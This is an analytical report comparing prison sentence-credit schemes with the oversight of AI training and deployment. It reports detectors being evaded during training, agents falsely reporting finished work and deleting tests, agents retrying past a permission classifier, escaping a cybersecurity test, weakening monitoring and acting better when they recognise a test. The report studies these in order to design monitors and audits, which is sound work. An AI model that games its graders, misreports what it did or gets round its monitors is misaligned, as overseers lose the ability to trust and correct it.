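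Researchers are still working out what determines which traits training favours. *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), by Apollo Research and staff of OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research, introduces a formal way to measure the training pressures that make a trait more or less common. It aims to replace verbal arguments about which traits will spread with quantities that people can compare and test. *Physics of RL* uses a toy mathematical model to suggest a hypothesis about one such pressure. More varied training should favour reward-seeking, because attention to the grader can raise reward in every kind of task, while a trick that works in only one kind gains nothing from the others. In the toy model, enough variety lets reward-seeking dominate even when it is very rare at the start.

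If this is right, the difference between chance gaps and predictable gaps becomes more important as models improve. A model that learns by trial and error can exploit only the gaps it comes across during training. A reward-seeking model could also exploit a gap it had only learned about, and its training record would not show this beforehand. Højmark and colleagues point out that further training may not remove the tendency, because a model that correctly anticipates its grader gets high reward, which leaves the algorithm nothing to correct.

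### Whether to train on detectors at all

Some researchers conclude that developers should use detectors only to check a model after training. Cundy and Gleave acknowledge the general case for this, writing that it "seems unwise to apply optimization pressure against monitoring metrics". They cite an experiment by Baker and colleagues at OpenAI, who penalised a model when its written reasoning revealed a plan to hack. The reasoning changed so that it no longer set off the monitor.

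The main problem is that training can destroy a detector's value as evidence. When half of the answers are lies, and a detector catches 57 percent of them and almost never flags a truthful answer, an unflagged answer has about a 70 percent chance of being truthful. After GRPO training on that detector, 93 percent of answers were lies and nearly all of them escaped a flag, so an unflagged answer had about a 7 percent chance of being truthful. A developer who relied on the detector would see almost no flags and might conclude that the model had become honest.

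This can happen even when training appears to succeed. Wong and colleagues trained a probe on hacks from earlier runs in the same coding environment, and hacking stayed low in new runs that used it. But the model's activations still shifted about as much as they had with the ordinary probe, which had failed to stop hacking.

Others argue that training on detectors is justified under the right conditions, partly because training without them usually rewards misconduct too. Without the detector, cheap labellers would reward lies, and without a monitor every coding run on the standard problems ended in hacking. The model trained using a detector with 95 percent recall lied in 8 percent of its answers, compared with 22 percent for the original Llama model. Cundy and Gleave recommend recall above 90 percent on the relevant kind of conduct, off-policy training, strong regularisation towards an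 honest model, and a separate monitor, kept out of training, that can show whether the model has adapted to the one used in training.

The evidence supports using strong detectors in training more than weak ones. A detector with 60 or 70 percent recall is useful for monitoring a model that has not been trained against it, but using it in on-policy training can produce the behaviour it was meant to prevent. Recall also has to hold for violations that emerge during training, which a test set from before training cannot establish.

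A held-out monitor is the natural way to find out, but it may share the weaknesses of the one used in training. When Wong and colleagues gave the hacks from their judge's runs to three other judges not used in training, their accuracy was also 30 to 34 percent lower than before. Making the original detector stricter can sometimes help. Many of the lies that Cundy and Gleave's detector missed still scored well above truthful answers, so a lower threshold would have caught them but also flagged more truthful answers.

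A held-out monitor also loses some of its independence if the developer uses it to choose between models. Suppose eight of ten training runs produce deceptive models and two produce honest ones. If the monitor passes both honest models and catches 90 percent of the deceptive ones, about 29 percent of the models that pass will be deceptive. If training has also weakened the monitor so that it catches only 60 percent of deceptive models, that share rises to about 62 percent.

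## Incident-free records as grounds for trusting deployed AI systems

In deployment, default credit means wider permissions, fewer approvals and longer runs without supervision. An agent keeps or gains this freedom as long as nobody flags a problem, and can lose it after an incident. This is closer to a prisoner's good time than to a training reward, which changes the policy immediately and can't be revoked later.

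But taking the credit away has different effects in the two settings. Unlike a prisoner who stands to lose days, an AI agent may not take next month's permissions into account at all, so withdrawing them mainly limits further harm. The loss can also be collective for AI systems, since a serious problem in one run can lead a developer to suspend every copy of the model, whereas a prisoner who fights loses only his own days.

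### How agents gain and lose freedom

Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* (2026) explains that Claude Code, the company's coding agent, originally asked the user to approve every file write and every shell command (an instruction to the operating system). Users could loosen this requirement. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that by June 2026, 49.5 percent of active users of the command-line version had written a rule that let some shell commands run without approval. About 5 percent of users allowed any command, and another 43 percent allowed programs such as Python to run any script, which is nearly as permissive. A quarter of interactive sessions started with the permission checks off.

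People also give AI agents more freedom as they gain experience with them. In an Anthropic study described by Resilient Cyber, users with fewer than 50 sessions approved everything automatically about 20 percent of the time, and users with 750 sessions did so more than 40 percent of the time. Anthropic called this a "steady accumulation of trust". Digital Watch's *AI agent autonomy rises as users gain trust in Anthropic's Claude Code* notes that experienced users also interrupted the agent more often. The rate rose from 5 to about 9 percent, according to reader's notes at jc-aiwiki. Many users had apparently stopped approving each step and instead intervened when something looked wrong, which works only for problems they notice.

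The study also found a "deployment overhang", meaning that models could handle more autonomy than people gave them. The Decoder reports that this finding is based partly on an estimate of the longest task a model can complete. But a model that can finish a five-hour task may still break rules while doing it, so the estimate is a poor guide to how much autonomy the model should have.

Claude Code's auto mode leaves most approvals to a classifier. Anthropic released the mode as a research preview in March 2026, made it available to all users in July, and made it the default on most individual and team plans in August. According to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, the agent can read files, and edit them inside the project folder, without a check. The classifier reviews riskier actions. It sees the user's messages and the agent's commands but not the agent's explanations, so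 the agent can't talk it into a bad decision.

When the classifier blocks an action, the agent can try another approach. After three blocks in a row, or twenty in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking the user. The agent then loses some freedom, but only because of the attempts the classifier caught. In one of Anthropic's tests, the classifier had a miss rate of 17 percent. At that rate, an agent that tries three times to do something forbidden has a 43 percent chance of succeeding at least once, if the misses are independent. Such persistence may be rare, since Anthropic reports that a blocked agent usually finds a safer way or asks the user.

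Developers extend a model's freedom in larger steps. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November 2026, describes three stages. Researchers first keep a model in an isolated environment, then staff use it under close monitoring, and finally the public gets access. OpenAI requires a review before a model moves to the next stage.

One of OpenAI's models, built to work on its own for very long periods, failed at the second stage. During limited internal use, the company saw unwanted behaviour that its evaluations had missed. It paused access, wrote new evaluations, strengthened the model and its safeguards, and restored access under monitoring. IT Brief New Zealand reports that several weeks later OpenAI had seen no serious circumvention of the safeguards. By then it had also adjusted the new controls, which were deliberately cautious at first, to interrupt the model less.

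### User ratings as a reward

Conduct in deployment can also affect the next round of training, because developers sometimes use user ratings as a reward. Like the evaluators that Lang and colleagues analysed, users see only part of what the system did. Someone using a coding agent may read its closing summary and check that the program runs without looking at every changed file.

*Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* (Zhang, 2026) describes a real session in which an agent had to update a set of tests. It deleted one that it could not convert, then reported the conversion as complete with a green tick. Suppose users give such a report a rating of 1, but would give 0.6 to an honest report that one test had failed. If a tenth of users find the deletion and rate the work 0, the false report still averages 0.9. At least four users in ten would have to find the deletion for the honest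 report to average as high a rating as the false one.

Users catch some problems that developers miss. In April 2025 an update made ChatGPT flatter people extravagantly and encourage impulsive decisions. According to Goodfire's *On Optimism for Interpretability*, user reports revealed this after pre-release testing had not. Flattery is easy to see because it is in the reply itself, but a user who enjoys it may rate the reply highly.

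OpenAI has also used the tone of conversations to decide what to investigate, rather than as a reward. Its AI judges look for conversations in which the user's mood worsens, then check whether ChatGPT did something wrong. These conversations are roughly twice as likely as others to contain problems, so they are worth searching. But if the user's mood worsens in one conversation in twenty, this search would miss about nine in ten of the conversations with problems. Keeping tone out of the reward avoids training the model to keep users cheerful about bad work.

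### What a spotless record supports

Suppose an agent completes n runs without a flag. As before, v is the violation rate, here per run, and q is the detection probability. Ignoring false flags, the chance that all n runs are clean is

(1 − qv)ⁿ ≈ e^(−nqv)

This falls to 5 percent when nqv is about 3, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. The 95 percent upper bound on the violation rate is therefore

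v ≤ 3/(nq)

After 1,000 runs with no flags, the 95 percent upper bound on the rate of violations per run is 0.3 percent if the monitor catches every violation, and 1 percent if it catches 30 percent of them. If the true rate were above the bound, the chance of seeing no flags would be less than one in twenty. Unlike the earlier Bayes calculation for a single clean period, the bound needs no prior estimate of how common violations are.

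Approval by a person can be a much weaker check than that. In a study for Anthropic, 1,053 paid testers worked on coding tasks, and each saw one clearly dangerous command among the ordinary requests for permission. Only 13.6 percent rejected it. The share was about 17 percent when the command came early in a session and about 5 percent when it came after 50 or more requests. The table shows what conclusions a clean record would support at these and other rates, if a run contains at most one violation.

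| Detection probability | Upper bound after 1,000 clean runs | Clean runs needed for a bound of 0.1% |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0.3% | 3,000 |
| 83% (auto mode classifier, real cases) | 0.36% | 3,600 |
| 30% | 1% | 10,000 |
| 13.6% (testers, overall) | 2.2% | 22,000 |
| 5% (testers after 50 requests) | 6% | 60,000 |

If no monitor is running, q is zero and no number of clean runs gives a bound. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents escaped a cybersecurity test and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. *Unread, Not Unreadable* (Henry, 2026) quotes OpenAI as saying that its current monitoring system would have alerted the security team more than a day before the break-in. The system wasn't running on those agents. OpenAI has since extended monitoring to all internal uses that involve tools, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI tightens model safeguards after security incident*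 (2026).

False flags can help reveal this kind of failure. Anthropic found that its classifier wrongly blocked 0.4 percent of harmless actions in real use. At that rate, the chance of 1,000 harmless actions passing without a flag is about 2 percent. An empty log may therefore be a reason to check that the monitor is on.

The bound depends on three assumptions that can fail: the runs are independent, the agent's behaviour stays the same, and the developer knows q.

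### Repeated runs and changing tasks

Trajectory Labs, an outside tester, tried to hijack coding agents with malicious instructions hidden in material such as web pages. It ran 72 scenarios ten times each, and Anthropic reports that none of the 720 attempts succeeded against three Claude models in auto mode. If the attempts were independent, the upper bound on the success rate is 0.4 percent. If a model responds the same way every time it is given the same scenario, the test amounts to only 72 trials, and the bound is 4 percent. Trajectory Labs had also tuned the attacks to an older Claude model, so attacks tuned to the newer models might succeed more often.

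A new model may not behave like the one that built up the record. OpenAI said that its earlier models gave up when their restrictions blocked a step, whereas the long-running model kept trying until it got round them. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter on AI, objects that a model's failure to find a way out is not reassuring if it was looking for one. The earlier models may have had clean records partly because they were unable to get round their restrictions, and the next model may be able to.

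Widening an agent's permissions changes what it does, even if the model stays the same. Suppose an agent has a clean record over 1,000 runs of ten steps each. With perfect detection, the upper bound on its violation rate is 0.03 percent per step. If its user lets it work alone for 500 steps at a time, and the rate per step stays the same, up to 14 percent of the longer runs could contain a violation. With q at 0.3, the figure is 39 percent. The rate per step may also rise. OpenAI warns that persistence gives long-running models more chances to take unwanted actions, including in ways that tests for shorter tasks may miss. If the agent gets access to a payment system for the first time, its record contains no payments.

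Zhang's figures show how much records can differ between settings. She and colleagues at Transluce, a research organisation, used a language model to check about 8,600 real coding sessions for severe cases of monitor evasion, in which the agent weakened monitoring or review without the user's permission. In some cases, agents merged code into the main version of a project without authorisation. The model flagged severe evasion in 1.9 percent of 4,990 sessions from SWE-chat, a public collection, and in 0.0 percent of 3,671 sessions from Transluce's own work.

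If that rounded figure means Transluce had no cases, the bound for its sessions is 0.08 percent, assuming the judge misses nothing. The rate in the public collection was more than 20 times that bound. The two groups may have differed in their users, tasks and models, and Zhang warns that the data can't support comparisons between models. But someone who used Transluce's record to estimate the rate for coding agents in general would have greatly underestimated it.

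### Detection rates measured on old cases

Developers measure q by giving a monitor examples of misconduct and counting how many it catches, so the result depends on the examples they choose. The figures for auto mode come from versions of the classifier tested between March and August 2026.

| Dangerous actions in the test | Share missed |
|---|---|
| 52 real cases of an agent exceeding its instructions | 17% |
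| 1,000 artificial attempts to leak data | 5.7% |
| The commands shown to the paid testers | 11% |
| Attacks by Apollo Research, before and after improvements | 12%, then 7% |

Anthropic calls the 17 percent miss rate "the honest number" because the cases arose in real work. With only 52 cases, the true rate could plausibly be from 9 to 30 percent. Employees had denied these actions at the time, or someone had flagged them afterwards, so the test set excludes dangerous actions that nobody noticed. Those may also be harder for a classifier to recognise.

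In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier detected the danger but wrongly treated the user as having agreed to it. Sometimes it relied on the user's approval of a similar action earlier in the session. Anthropic writes that "one approval isn't a pattern", and the same is true when a person extends an agent's permissions after a few good runs.

OpenAI tested the new safeguards on its long-running model by replaying situations where the model had misbehaved. The safeguards caught considerably more of the misconduct, and OpenAI judged everything they missed to be low in severity. This is good evidence that the same failures would be less likely to go unnoticed again. Mowshowitz objects that the test does not show how the system would catch failures nobody had anticipated. He accepts that releasing models gradually can work if developers use each failure to find the underlying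 problem, but thinks that patching one failure after another causes more problems later.

OpenAI has acknowledged that it could not yet confidently measure how many violations its monitor missed in open-ended real use, IT Brief UK reports. OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) lists audits of current internal traffic alongside tests on recorded incidents and simulated attacks. The audits are the best of these for estimating q, because they can find kinds of misconduct that are missing from the recorded incidents. People outside a company usually know neither n nor q. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* gives the public some figures on how well the company can oversee its own agents.

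The average detection rate also hides predictable gaps. A monitor that catches 83 percent of violations overall may never catch one particular kind, and then no number of clean runs can put a bound on how often that kind occurs. The experiments with lie detectors showed that training against a monitor can create such gaps.

Detection may also get harder as models improve. The UK AI Security Institute has been tracking the properties that make it possible to catch an agent's misconduct, and *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026) reports that many of them are weakening, some faster than the institute had expected. One concern is that many monitors read a model's written reasoning, and newer models can do more of their thinking without writing it down. Claude Mythos 5.2, for example, is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems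 this way, according to Lindsey (2026) in *Interpretability team priorities update*. OpenAI has found the written reasoning of GPT-6 Astra harder to monitor than that of GPT-5.6 Sol.

Anthropic is developing monitors that examine a model's internal activity, and already runs some in production. Lindsey says these monitors are not yet reliable enough to be a primary defence. A developer who replaces a model but keeps the old estimate of q may set the upper bound on violations too low.

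### When a model recognises a test

Before a model has any record in deployment, developers rely on its record in tests. That record can mislead if the model behaves better in situations it identifies as tests. Google DeepMind's interpretability team discusses an example in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (December 2025). Claude Sonnet 4.5 showed no misaligned behaviour on Anthropic's existing tests, but the rate rose to roughly 8 percent when researchers altered the model's internal activity to suppress its awareness of being tested.

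The obvious explanation is that the model behaved well partly because it recognised the tests. If so, running the same tests more often would have lowered the upper bound without changing the rate that mattered, which was near 8 percent. But the change may have affected more than test awareness, since a model that is less suspicious of an odd scenario might also be less cautious within it. Even if the first explanation is right, 8 percent isn't an estimate for everyday use, because developers write these tests to provoke misconduct and most real tasks offer much less temptation.

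Zhang and colleagues chose to study real sessions partly because doing so avoids much of this problem. Their 1.9 percent figure shows that severe misconduct occurs outside artificial tests. It can't show whether the same agents would have behaved better under test, because the researchers had no matching test results for them.

OpenAI's evaluations were written for shorter tasks, so they may have missed the long-running model's misconduct simply because they ended before it began, whether or not the model recognised them as tests. Longer tests would solve that problem, but would do little about a model that behaves well because it knows it is being tested.

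A model could also mistake real use for a test, or behave better whenever it believes someone is watching. Its record during a limited, closely monitored release would then be accurate for those conditions but a poor guide to how it behaves with less supervision. Developers who loosen the controls because of such a record also change the conditions that produced it.

### Is default trust still reasonable?

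Checking every action takes a lot of work, and most of what agents do is harmless. Constant approval requests also wear out the people who answer them. Users approve 97 percent of Claude Code's permission requests, and Anthropic thinks many users approve by reflex. In the tester study, Anthropic's classifier blocked 89 percent of the dangerous commands. In 800 of the 1,053 cases, it blocked a command the tester had approved, while testers rejected a command it would have allowed in only six.

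Suppose an agent makes 10,000 requests and ten of them are dangerous. A user as attentive as the testers would stop one or two. The classifier would stop about nine. At the false-flag rate Anthropic measured earlier, it would also block about 40 harmless actions, but the agent can usually recover from a wrong block by trying something else. Business customers who adopted auto mode produced about 25 percent more pull requests (proposed code changes), though they may have differed from other customers to begin with.

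Data from real use support the same conclusion. Among sessions that Anthropic's safety system flagged, 6.3 percent of those with manual approval and 2.4 percent of those in auto mode contained a serious harmful action the user hadn't explicitly asked for. However, users chose their own mode, and the comparison excludes unflagged sessions.

These results are a strong argument for replacing an inattentive reviewer with a good monitor, but a weaker one for relying on a clean record. The testers were working on someone else's code in an artificial environment, and might have read more carefully if a mistake could have destroyed their own work. Users reject 39 percent of the plans that Claude presents for approval, so they do pay attention when a request involves a real decision. Anthropic accepts that auto mode is arguably a step backwards for someone who reviews every action carefully.

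How much trust a record justifies also depends on what a violation would cost. Suppose a careful review costs $5 per run and would prevent any violation. After 1,000 runs with no detected violations, if each violation had a 30 percent chance of being detected, up to 1 percent of runs could still contain one. If a violation costs $100 to fix, skipping the review is worthwhile because it saves $5 per run and risks at most about $1. If a violation could do $1 million of damage to a production database, skipping the review risks up to $10,000 per run.

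Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to production systems themselves. An engineer in Anthropic's *Running auto mode in production* follows a similar rule. He uses auto mode for all of his own coding, often in three or four sessions at once, but approves each action himself when the work affects other teams.

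## Audits, verified credit, self-reports and other changes to the scheme

Prison staff cannot watch every cell, and developers cannot carefully read all of the hundred thousand answers in a training run, although an engineer can approve every risky action on a few projects. Several changes to the default scheme are meant to work with partial monitoring by making credit depend less on what it misses.

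### Random audits

In the year to March 2026, staff in English and Welsh prisons found drugs on 26,630 occasions, 1 percent more than the year before, and mobile phones on 11,916, 2 percent fewer. The Ministry of Justice's *HMPPS Annual Digest 2025-26* (2026), which reports these figures, warns that a rise in finds may only mean that staff found more of what was already there. The figures don't show whether prisoners had more drugs or fewer phones, because staff don't choose at random where to search.

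A random audit avoids this problem. The authority picks cases at random, whether or not a monitor flagged them, and examines each one fully. The share of sampled cases with violations is an estimate of v, the violation rate in all cases. The share of those violations that the monitor had flagged is an estimate of its recall.

Once the authority knows the recall, it can interpret the flags on everything it did not audit. Suppose a monitor reads every case, flags 2 percent of them and has a recall of 25 percent. If false flags are negligible, the flagged cases are a quarter of all violations, so the true rate is about 8 percent. In general, if φ is the share of cases flagged,

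φ = qv + f(1 − v), so v = (φ − f) / (q − f)

where q is the recall, since coverage is complete. False flags can change the answer a lot. If the monitor wrongly flags 1 percent of compliant cases, the same 2 percent of flags implies a violation rate of about 4 percent instead of 8.

An audit measures the violation rate more precisely than it measures recall. If 8 percent of cases contain a violation, an audit of 500 cases will find about 40 and estimate the rate to within about 2.4 percentage points. The estimate of recall depends on those 40 cases alone, so it could be wrong by 13 points in either direction. Estimating recall to within 5 points would take an audit of about 3,600 cases.

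A random sample can include kinds of violation that nobody thought to look for, but only a large one is likely to include rare violations. An audit of 500 cases has only about a one in ten chance of including a violation that occurs once in 5,000 cases.

### Random drug tests in prisons

Prisons in England and Wales run an audit of this kind for drugs. Each month, a computer system draws 5 percent of each prison's population, or 10 percent if the prison holds fewer than 400 people, and staff test them. The Ministry of Justice's *Guide to HMPPS Annual Digest 2025-26* (2026) explains that refusing a test is a disciplinary offence that can add days in custody. In 2019-20 only 2 percent refused. Counting them all as positive would have raised the 21 percent positive rate by less than two points.

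That 21 percent, from 2017-18, is the last national figure that the ministry considers robust, partly because the pandemic interrupted testing in 2020 and many prisons have not consistently met their required testing levels since. According to the National Audit Office's *The costs of tackling drug harms in prisons* (2026), testing in 2024-25 fell more than 3,000 tests short of the number needed for a robust estimate. The following year, staff carried out 56,679 tests, more than in the year before the pandemic, but only 82 of the roughly 120 prisons that would normally test met their required level every month.

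The rate of positive drug tests varies considerably between prisons, so a national average would depend on which prisons managed to test. HM Inspectorate of Prisons' *Chief Inspector: overwhelming ingress of illegal drugs is destabilising prisons* reports that the rate frequently exceeded 30 percent. Choosing prisoners at random within each prison doesn't solve this problem if the prisons that complete their tests differ from the rest.

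The tests also missed some drugs. In 2018-19 and 2019-20, the laboratory could not identify two new synthetic compounds that were circulating, so the results for those years understate drug use. The ministry now checks twice a year for new drugs and no longer needs legislation to add them to the test. Adding a drug still involves some delay because the laboratory has to produce a reference sample of each new compound.

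A positive result on one of these tests can also add days to a prisoner's time in custody, so prisoners have a reason to switch to drugs that the tests don't cover. Switching would make the estimate less accurate. An audit used only for measurement would avoid this incentive, but the prison would have to leave the violations it found unpunished.

Running the tests also takes staff away from other work. Strang and Wadsworth (2025), in *Tackling Drug Misuse in Prisons*, studied six prisons and found that staffing problems, delays and limited cooperation between teams kept the prisons from testing as planned. Staff generally thought the monthly targets harmed wider efforts against drugs.

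### Random review in AI training

Drawing a fair sample is easier in AI training because the developer has every answer on file, but examining each answer fully is expensive. With the rewards in the lie detector experiment, lying stops being the better choice once labellers catch a third of all lies. Expensive labellers who reviewed answers at random would therefore have to review a third of them. If one answer in ten were a lie, a detector with a recall of one third and no false flags would give the same incentive while sending only 3.3 percent of answers for review.

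Cundy and Gleave likewise find that using the detector takes fewer expensive labels than random review, but only if the model does not adapt to the detector. Random review misses answers by chance, so training cannot learn to exploit which ones it misses, although it can still exploit anything the expensive labellers fail to recognise. A developer could use a detector to choose most of the answers for review and a smaller random sample to check whether the detector's recall is falling.

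### Scaled penalties

Audits can also determine deductions. Let a be the share of cases audited, and L the deduction that the authority would impose if it caught every violation. If it deducts L/a for each violation an audit finds, the average loss per violation is

a × (L/a) = L

Auditing 5 percent of cases and multiplying the penalty by 20 gives the same average loss as auditing every case at the original penalty. As in Becker's analysis, a larger penalty makes up for a lower chance of detection. A practical advantage here is that the authority sets the audit rate, so it doesn't have to estimate it.

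Caps on penalties often prevent them from being raised enough to offset a low chance of detection. An English adjudicator can add at most 84 days for one incident. With 5 percent of prisoners tested each month, a prisoner who used drugs throughout a month would lose at most 4.2 days on average, even if the test were perfect and every adjudicator imposed the maximum. The penalty would have to be 200 days to match a guaranteed loss of 10 days.

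False findings become rarer but much more severe. In the earlier example, 20 of 1,000 compliant prisoners wrongly lost 40 days each. If the prison audited only 5 percent of the prisoners, about one would wrongly lose days, but that prisoner would lose 800. Keeping someone in prison for more than two extra years because of a random draw and a faulty test would be hard to justify.

If auditors recognise only a share r of the violations they examine, the average loss falls to rL, and the multiplier must rise to 1/(ar). With a 5 percent audit rate and r at one half, the multiplier is 40. This correction works only when the auditors' misses are random. For a drug that the test cannot identify, r is zero, so no multiplier deters its use.

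The losses are also very noisy. A single violation leads to no deduction 95 percent of the time and a deduction of 20L the rest of the time, so the standard deviation is about 4.4L. This averages out over thousands of violations, but a training algorithm adjusts the policy after every batch. If a batch contains four hacks, the audit has an 81 percent chance of missing all of them. Training therefore strengthens hacking after about four out of five such batches and weakens it sharply after the rest.

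If each adjustment to the model is small and proportional to the reward, the scaled penalty still has the right effect on average. GRPO breaks this proportion by dividing by the group's standard deviation. With 5 percent of answers audited, the earlier example of a hack grouped with fifteen failed answers would give the hack an average advantage of about +3.5 even with the scaled penalty, so training would strongly favour hacking. Skipping the division restores the proportion, but the 3.0 penalty from the coding experiments would then become 60 in a task where the highest reward is 3.5, and one false finding could undo what the model had learned from many honest answers.

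### Paying only for checked conduct

Under verified credit, a hidden violation no longer earns the credit on top of the gain from the violation, but someone has to check the answers. If a careful review takes ten minutes, checking the hundred thousand answers in one of the coding runs would take about 17,000 hours. A developer could check 5 percent and leave the rest out of the update, but would then have to generate 20 answers for every one the model learns from.

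Checks also favour conduct that leaves clear evidence, such as finishing a prison course. Running a program's tests is easier than judging whether its design will cause trouble in a year. If only checked conduct earns credit, effort is likely to shift towards conduct the checker can confirm.

Verified credit can also reward a display of compliance. Wong and colleagues identified features that made hacks more likely to escape their judge, then compared how common the features were in runs with and without the judge. The share of hacks with an explanation after the code rose from 5 percent without the judge to 29 percent with it, and the share that printed test cases with labels rose from 5 to 21 percent. A few hacks in the runs with the judge printed "All tests passed!", which none had done without it.

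The judge was less accurate on hacks with these features, but the correlations were only −0.03 or −0.04. Comments in the code had a stronger negative correlation with the judge's accuracy (−0.12), but they did not become more common. The model evidently learned to add material that looked like evidence, but no single feature explains why the judge missed so many hacks. This judge imposed penalties instead of awarding verified credit, but a scheme that rewarded the model only when the judge approved would give it at least as much reason to persuade the judge.

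A checker is harder to mislead if it gathers its own evidence. In the coding environment, it could run the tests in a separate program that the answer cannot change, which would close the loophole. But most conduct cannot be checked with anything like a unit test.

Incentivised Substance Free Living wings are the closest thing in English prisons to verified credit for everyday conduct. More than 80 prisons had one by April 2024. Prisoners sign an agreement and take voluntary drug tests, and in return may get benefits such as gym equipment, cooking facilities, music lessons or priority for family visits. Staff celebrate negative results, and prisoners who test positive get further support.

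*A Process Evaluation of Incentivised Substance Free Living Wings in Three Prisons* (Strang, Williamson and Wadsworth, 2025) draws on interviews and focus groups with 25 staff and 28 prisoners, who described the wings as clean, calm and helpful for staying off drugs. An earlier pilot in ten prisons reported less violence and drug use, but it also introduced body scanners and detection dogs, so the wings may not have caused the improvement. Guidance encourages prisons to select motivated staff and residents, who might have done better than others on any wing. The Ministry of Justice ran a randomised trial alongside the interviews to test whether the wings make prisons more stable.

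The benefits on these wings don't shorten anyone's sentence. A negative test verifies only that a prisoner has not recently taken one of the listed drugs, so it can't show whether the prisoner has a hidden phone.

### Waiting for later evidence

Evidence of a violation can arrive long after the event. An informant may name a drug dealer, or a developer may build a monitor that recognises hacks the old one missed. To allow for this, an authority can delay credit, or award it at once and keep the power to revoke it.

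Adding a second check can greatly reduce the deduction needed. If the first monitor catches 30 percent of violations and a later one catches 60 percent of those remaining, the detection probability rises to 72 percent. Without false flags, the smallest sufficient deduction falls from 3.3 to 1.4 times the gain. The improvement is much smaller if the later monitor has the same weaknesses as the first, as happened with the three judges that Wong and colleagues kept out of training.

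In prisons, this evidence can reduce credit only until the credit vests. When credit vests only on release, as federal credit now does, prisoners can still lose days for an old violation, but those who comply wait longer to be certain of their release date. Old conduct is also hard to re-examine, because an unobserved month in a cell leaves little evidence.

AI systems can leave much better records than prisoners do. A developer who stores an agent's logs can check them again later with a newer monitor, then withdraw the agent's permissions if it finds violations. The newer monitor can catch violations that the old one missed, but not in steps that nobody logged. Withdrawing permissions also can't undo harm that the agent has already caused.

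Revoking a reward after training is much harder. The reward for an undetected hack has already changed the model's parameters, and the changed model wrote the next batch of answers, which determined the next update. Subtracting the original update at the end of the run would not remove its influence on the later answers or on the hundreds of updates computed from them.

Feng, Goodman and colleagues (2026) show in *When Do Models Admit They Are Wrong?* how sensitive this process can be. They trained small language models on arithmetic puzzles and measured how often the models admitted that an attempt had failed. In one test, they saved the complete state of a run at step 150 and continued it ten times, changing only the random sampling of the model's answers. By step 300, the resulting models admitted between 11 and 88 percent of their failures. This was the widest spread among eight such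 tests, and the median standard deviation across the tests was 10 percentage points.

A developer who discovers a rewarded hack can return to a copy of the model saved before the hack spread and retrain from there with a better monitor. The developer then has to repeat the lost training steps and run the tests again, since the new model may differ from the old one in ways unrelated to the hack. Penalising the hack in further training takes less compute, but it adds a new influence on the model without removing the influence of the earlier rewards.

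Delaying the reward would avoid having to reverse it, but on-policy training depends on scoring answers soon after the model writes them. If the score arrives a hundred steps later, it applies to answers from an outdated policy. Developers can more easily delay credit between stages, for example by re-examining the logs of a whole run before using the model in the next run.

### Smaller deductions for people who report themselves

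An authority can also ask people to report their own violations. Louis Kaplow and Steven Shavell (1994), in *Optimal Law Enforcement with Self-Reporting of Behavior*, worked out how much to reduce the penalty in return. A violator who stays silent loses qL on average. If the deduction for a reported violation is s, reporting is at least as good when

s ≤ qL

If the authority sets s just below qL, violators report themselves, and deterrence barely changes because the expected loss from a violation is almost the same as before. The authority no longer has to spend resources finding the people who report, and those people take a certain loss of s instead of risking the larger loss L.

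Suppose a prisoner has been in a fight that no officer saw, the deduction for fighting is 40 days, and the chance of detection is 12.5 percent. A prisoner who stays silent loses 5 days on average, and so should report the fight if the deduction for a reported fight is less than 5 days. If the chance of detection is 5 percent, that threshold falls to 2 days. With no chance of detection, the prisoner would have no reason to accept even a one-day deduction. Self-reports can therefore reduce the cost of monitoring but can't replace it.

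The deduction for a self-reported violation may have to be smaller still, because a prisoner who reports a phone also has to hand it over and gets a disciplinary record. In the prison that Poole and Regoli studied, such a record strongly predicted further write-ups for black prisoners. The Dutch prisoners who admitted violations missing from their files were talking to researchers, not to officers who could take away credit.

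### Rewarding an AI model's report separately

The same condition applies if an AI model's report affects its task reward. In the example of sixteen answers, a hack was detected with probability one quarter and a detected hack lost 3.0, so a model that stayed silent about a hack lost 0.75 on average. If an admission always led to the full deduction, the model would lose 2.25 more by admitting the hack than by staying silent, and training would favour silence. The developer could limit the deduction for admitted hacks to 0.75, but this limit would have to fall whenever the policy got better at evading the monitor.

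OpenAI's *How confessions can keep language models honest* (2025) describes a method in which a system message asks the model for a second output, called a confession, after it finishes its answer. In the confession, the model lists the instructions it should have followed, assesses whether it followed each one, and notes any uncertainties. A separate reward model scores the confession for honesty, and that score applies only to the confession, so admitting a violation doesn't reduce the reward for the answer.

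*Why We Are Excited About Confessions* (Barak, Wu and colleagues, 2026) compares this to an anonymous tip line where the model can turn itself in, collect a reward and keep what it gained from the violation. In Kaplow and Shavell's terms, s is zero. The confession adds no deterrence, and an admitted hack still gets its full task reward, so training continues to favour the hack. A developer who used confessions to deduct task reward would link the two rewards again and give the model an incentive to stay silent.

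Barak and colleagues argue that an admission is easier to verify than a claim of full compliance, because the grader has to confirm only one fault instead of ruling out every possible one. This is another reason to score the confession separately from the answer, since otherwise an answer containing an obvious violation to admit could earn more than an honest one.

Graders of confessions also make mistakes, but they can still reward honesty more than lying. Suppose an honest attempt at a hard coding problem passes 10 percent of the time and a hack passes 50 percent of the time, so hacking earns more. In the confession, a false denial might also fool the grader 50 percent of the time, but the model can easily point to the line where it cheated. If the grader accepts that admission more than half the time, admitting the hack earns more than denying it.

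OpenAI tested this by using the same weak judge to score answers and confessions. The model had to write sentences with set numbers of words, and the judge was bad at counting words. The model learned to write "(12)" after sentences that did not have twelve words, and the judge got worse at recognising failures in the answers. But the model's confessions became more honest during training, and it eventually admitted nearly all of its failures.

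OpenAI tested a version of GPT-5 Thinking in situations designed to provoke misconduct. Averaged across the tests, the model violated its instructions and failed to confess in 4.4 percent of cases. The share of violations that went unconfessed is higher, because the 4.4 percent is a share of all cases, including those without a violation. If the model had violated instructions in 20 percent of cases, for example, it would have failed to confess 22 percent of its violations. About 95 percent of its reports of no violation would still have been true, whereas assuming that every answer complied would have been right 80 percent of the time. OpenAI describes the work as a proof of concept, with limited computing power and data.

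### Later results on self-reports

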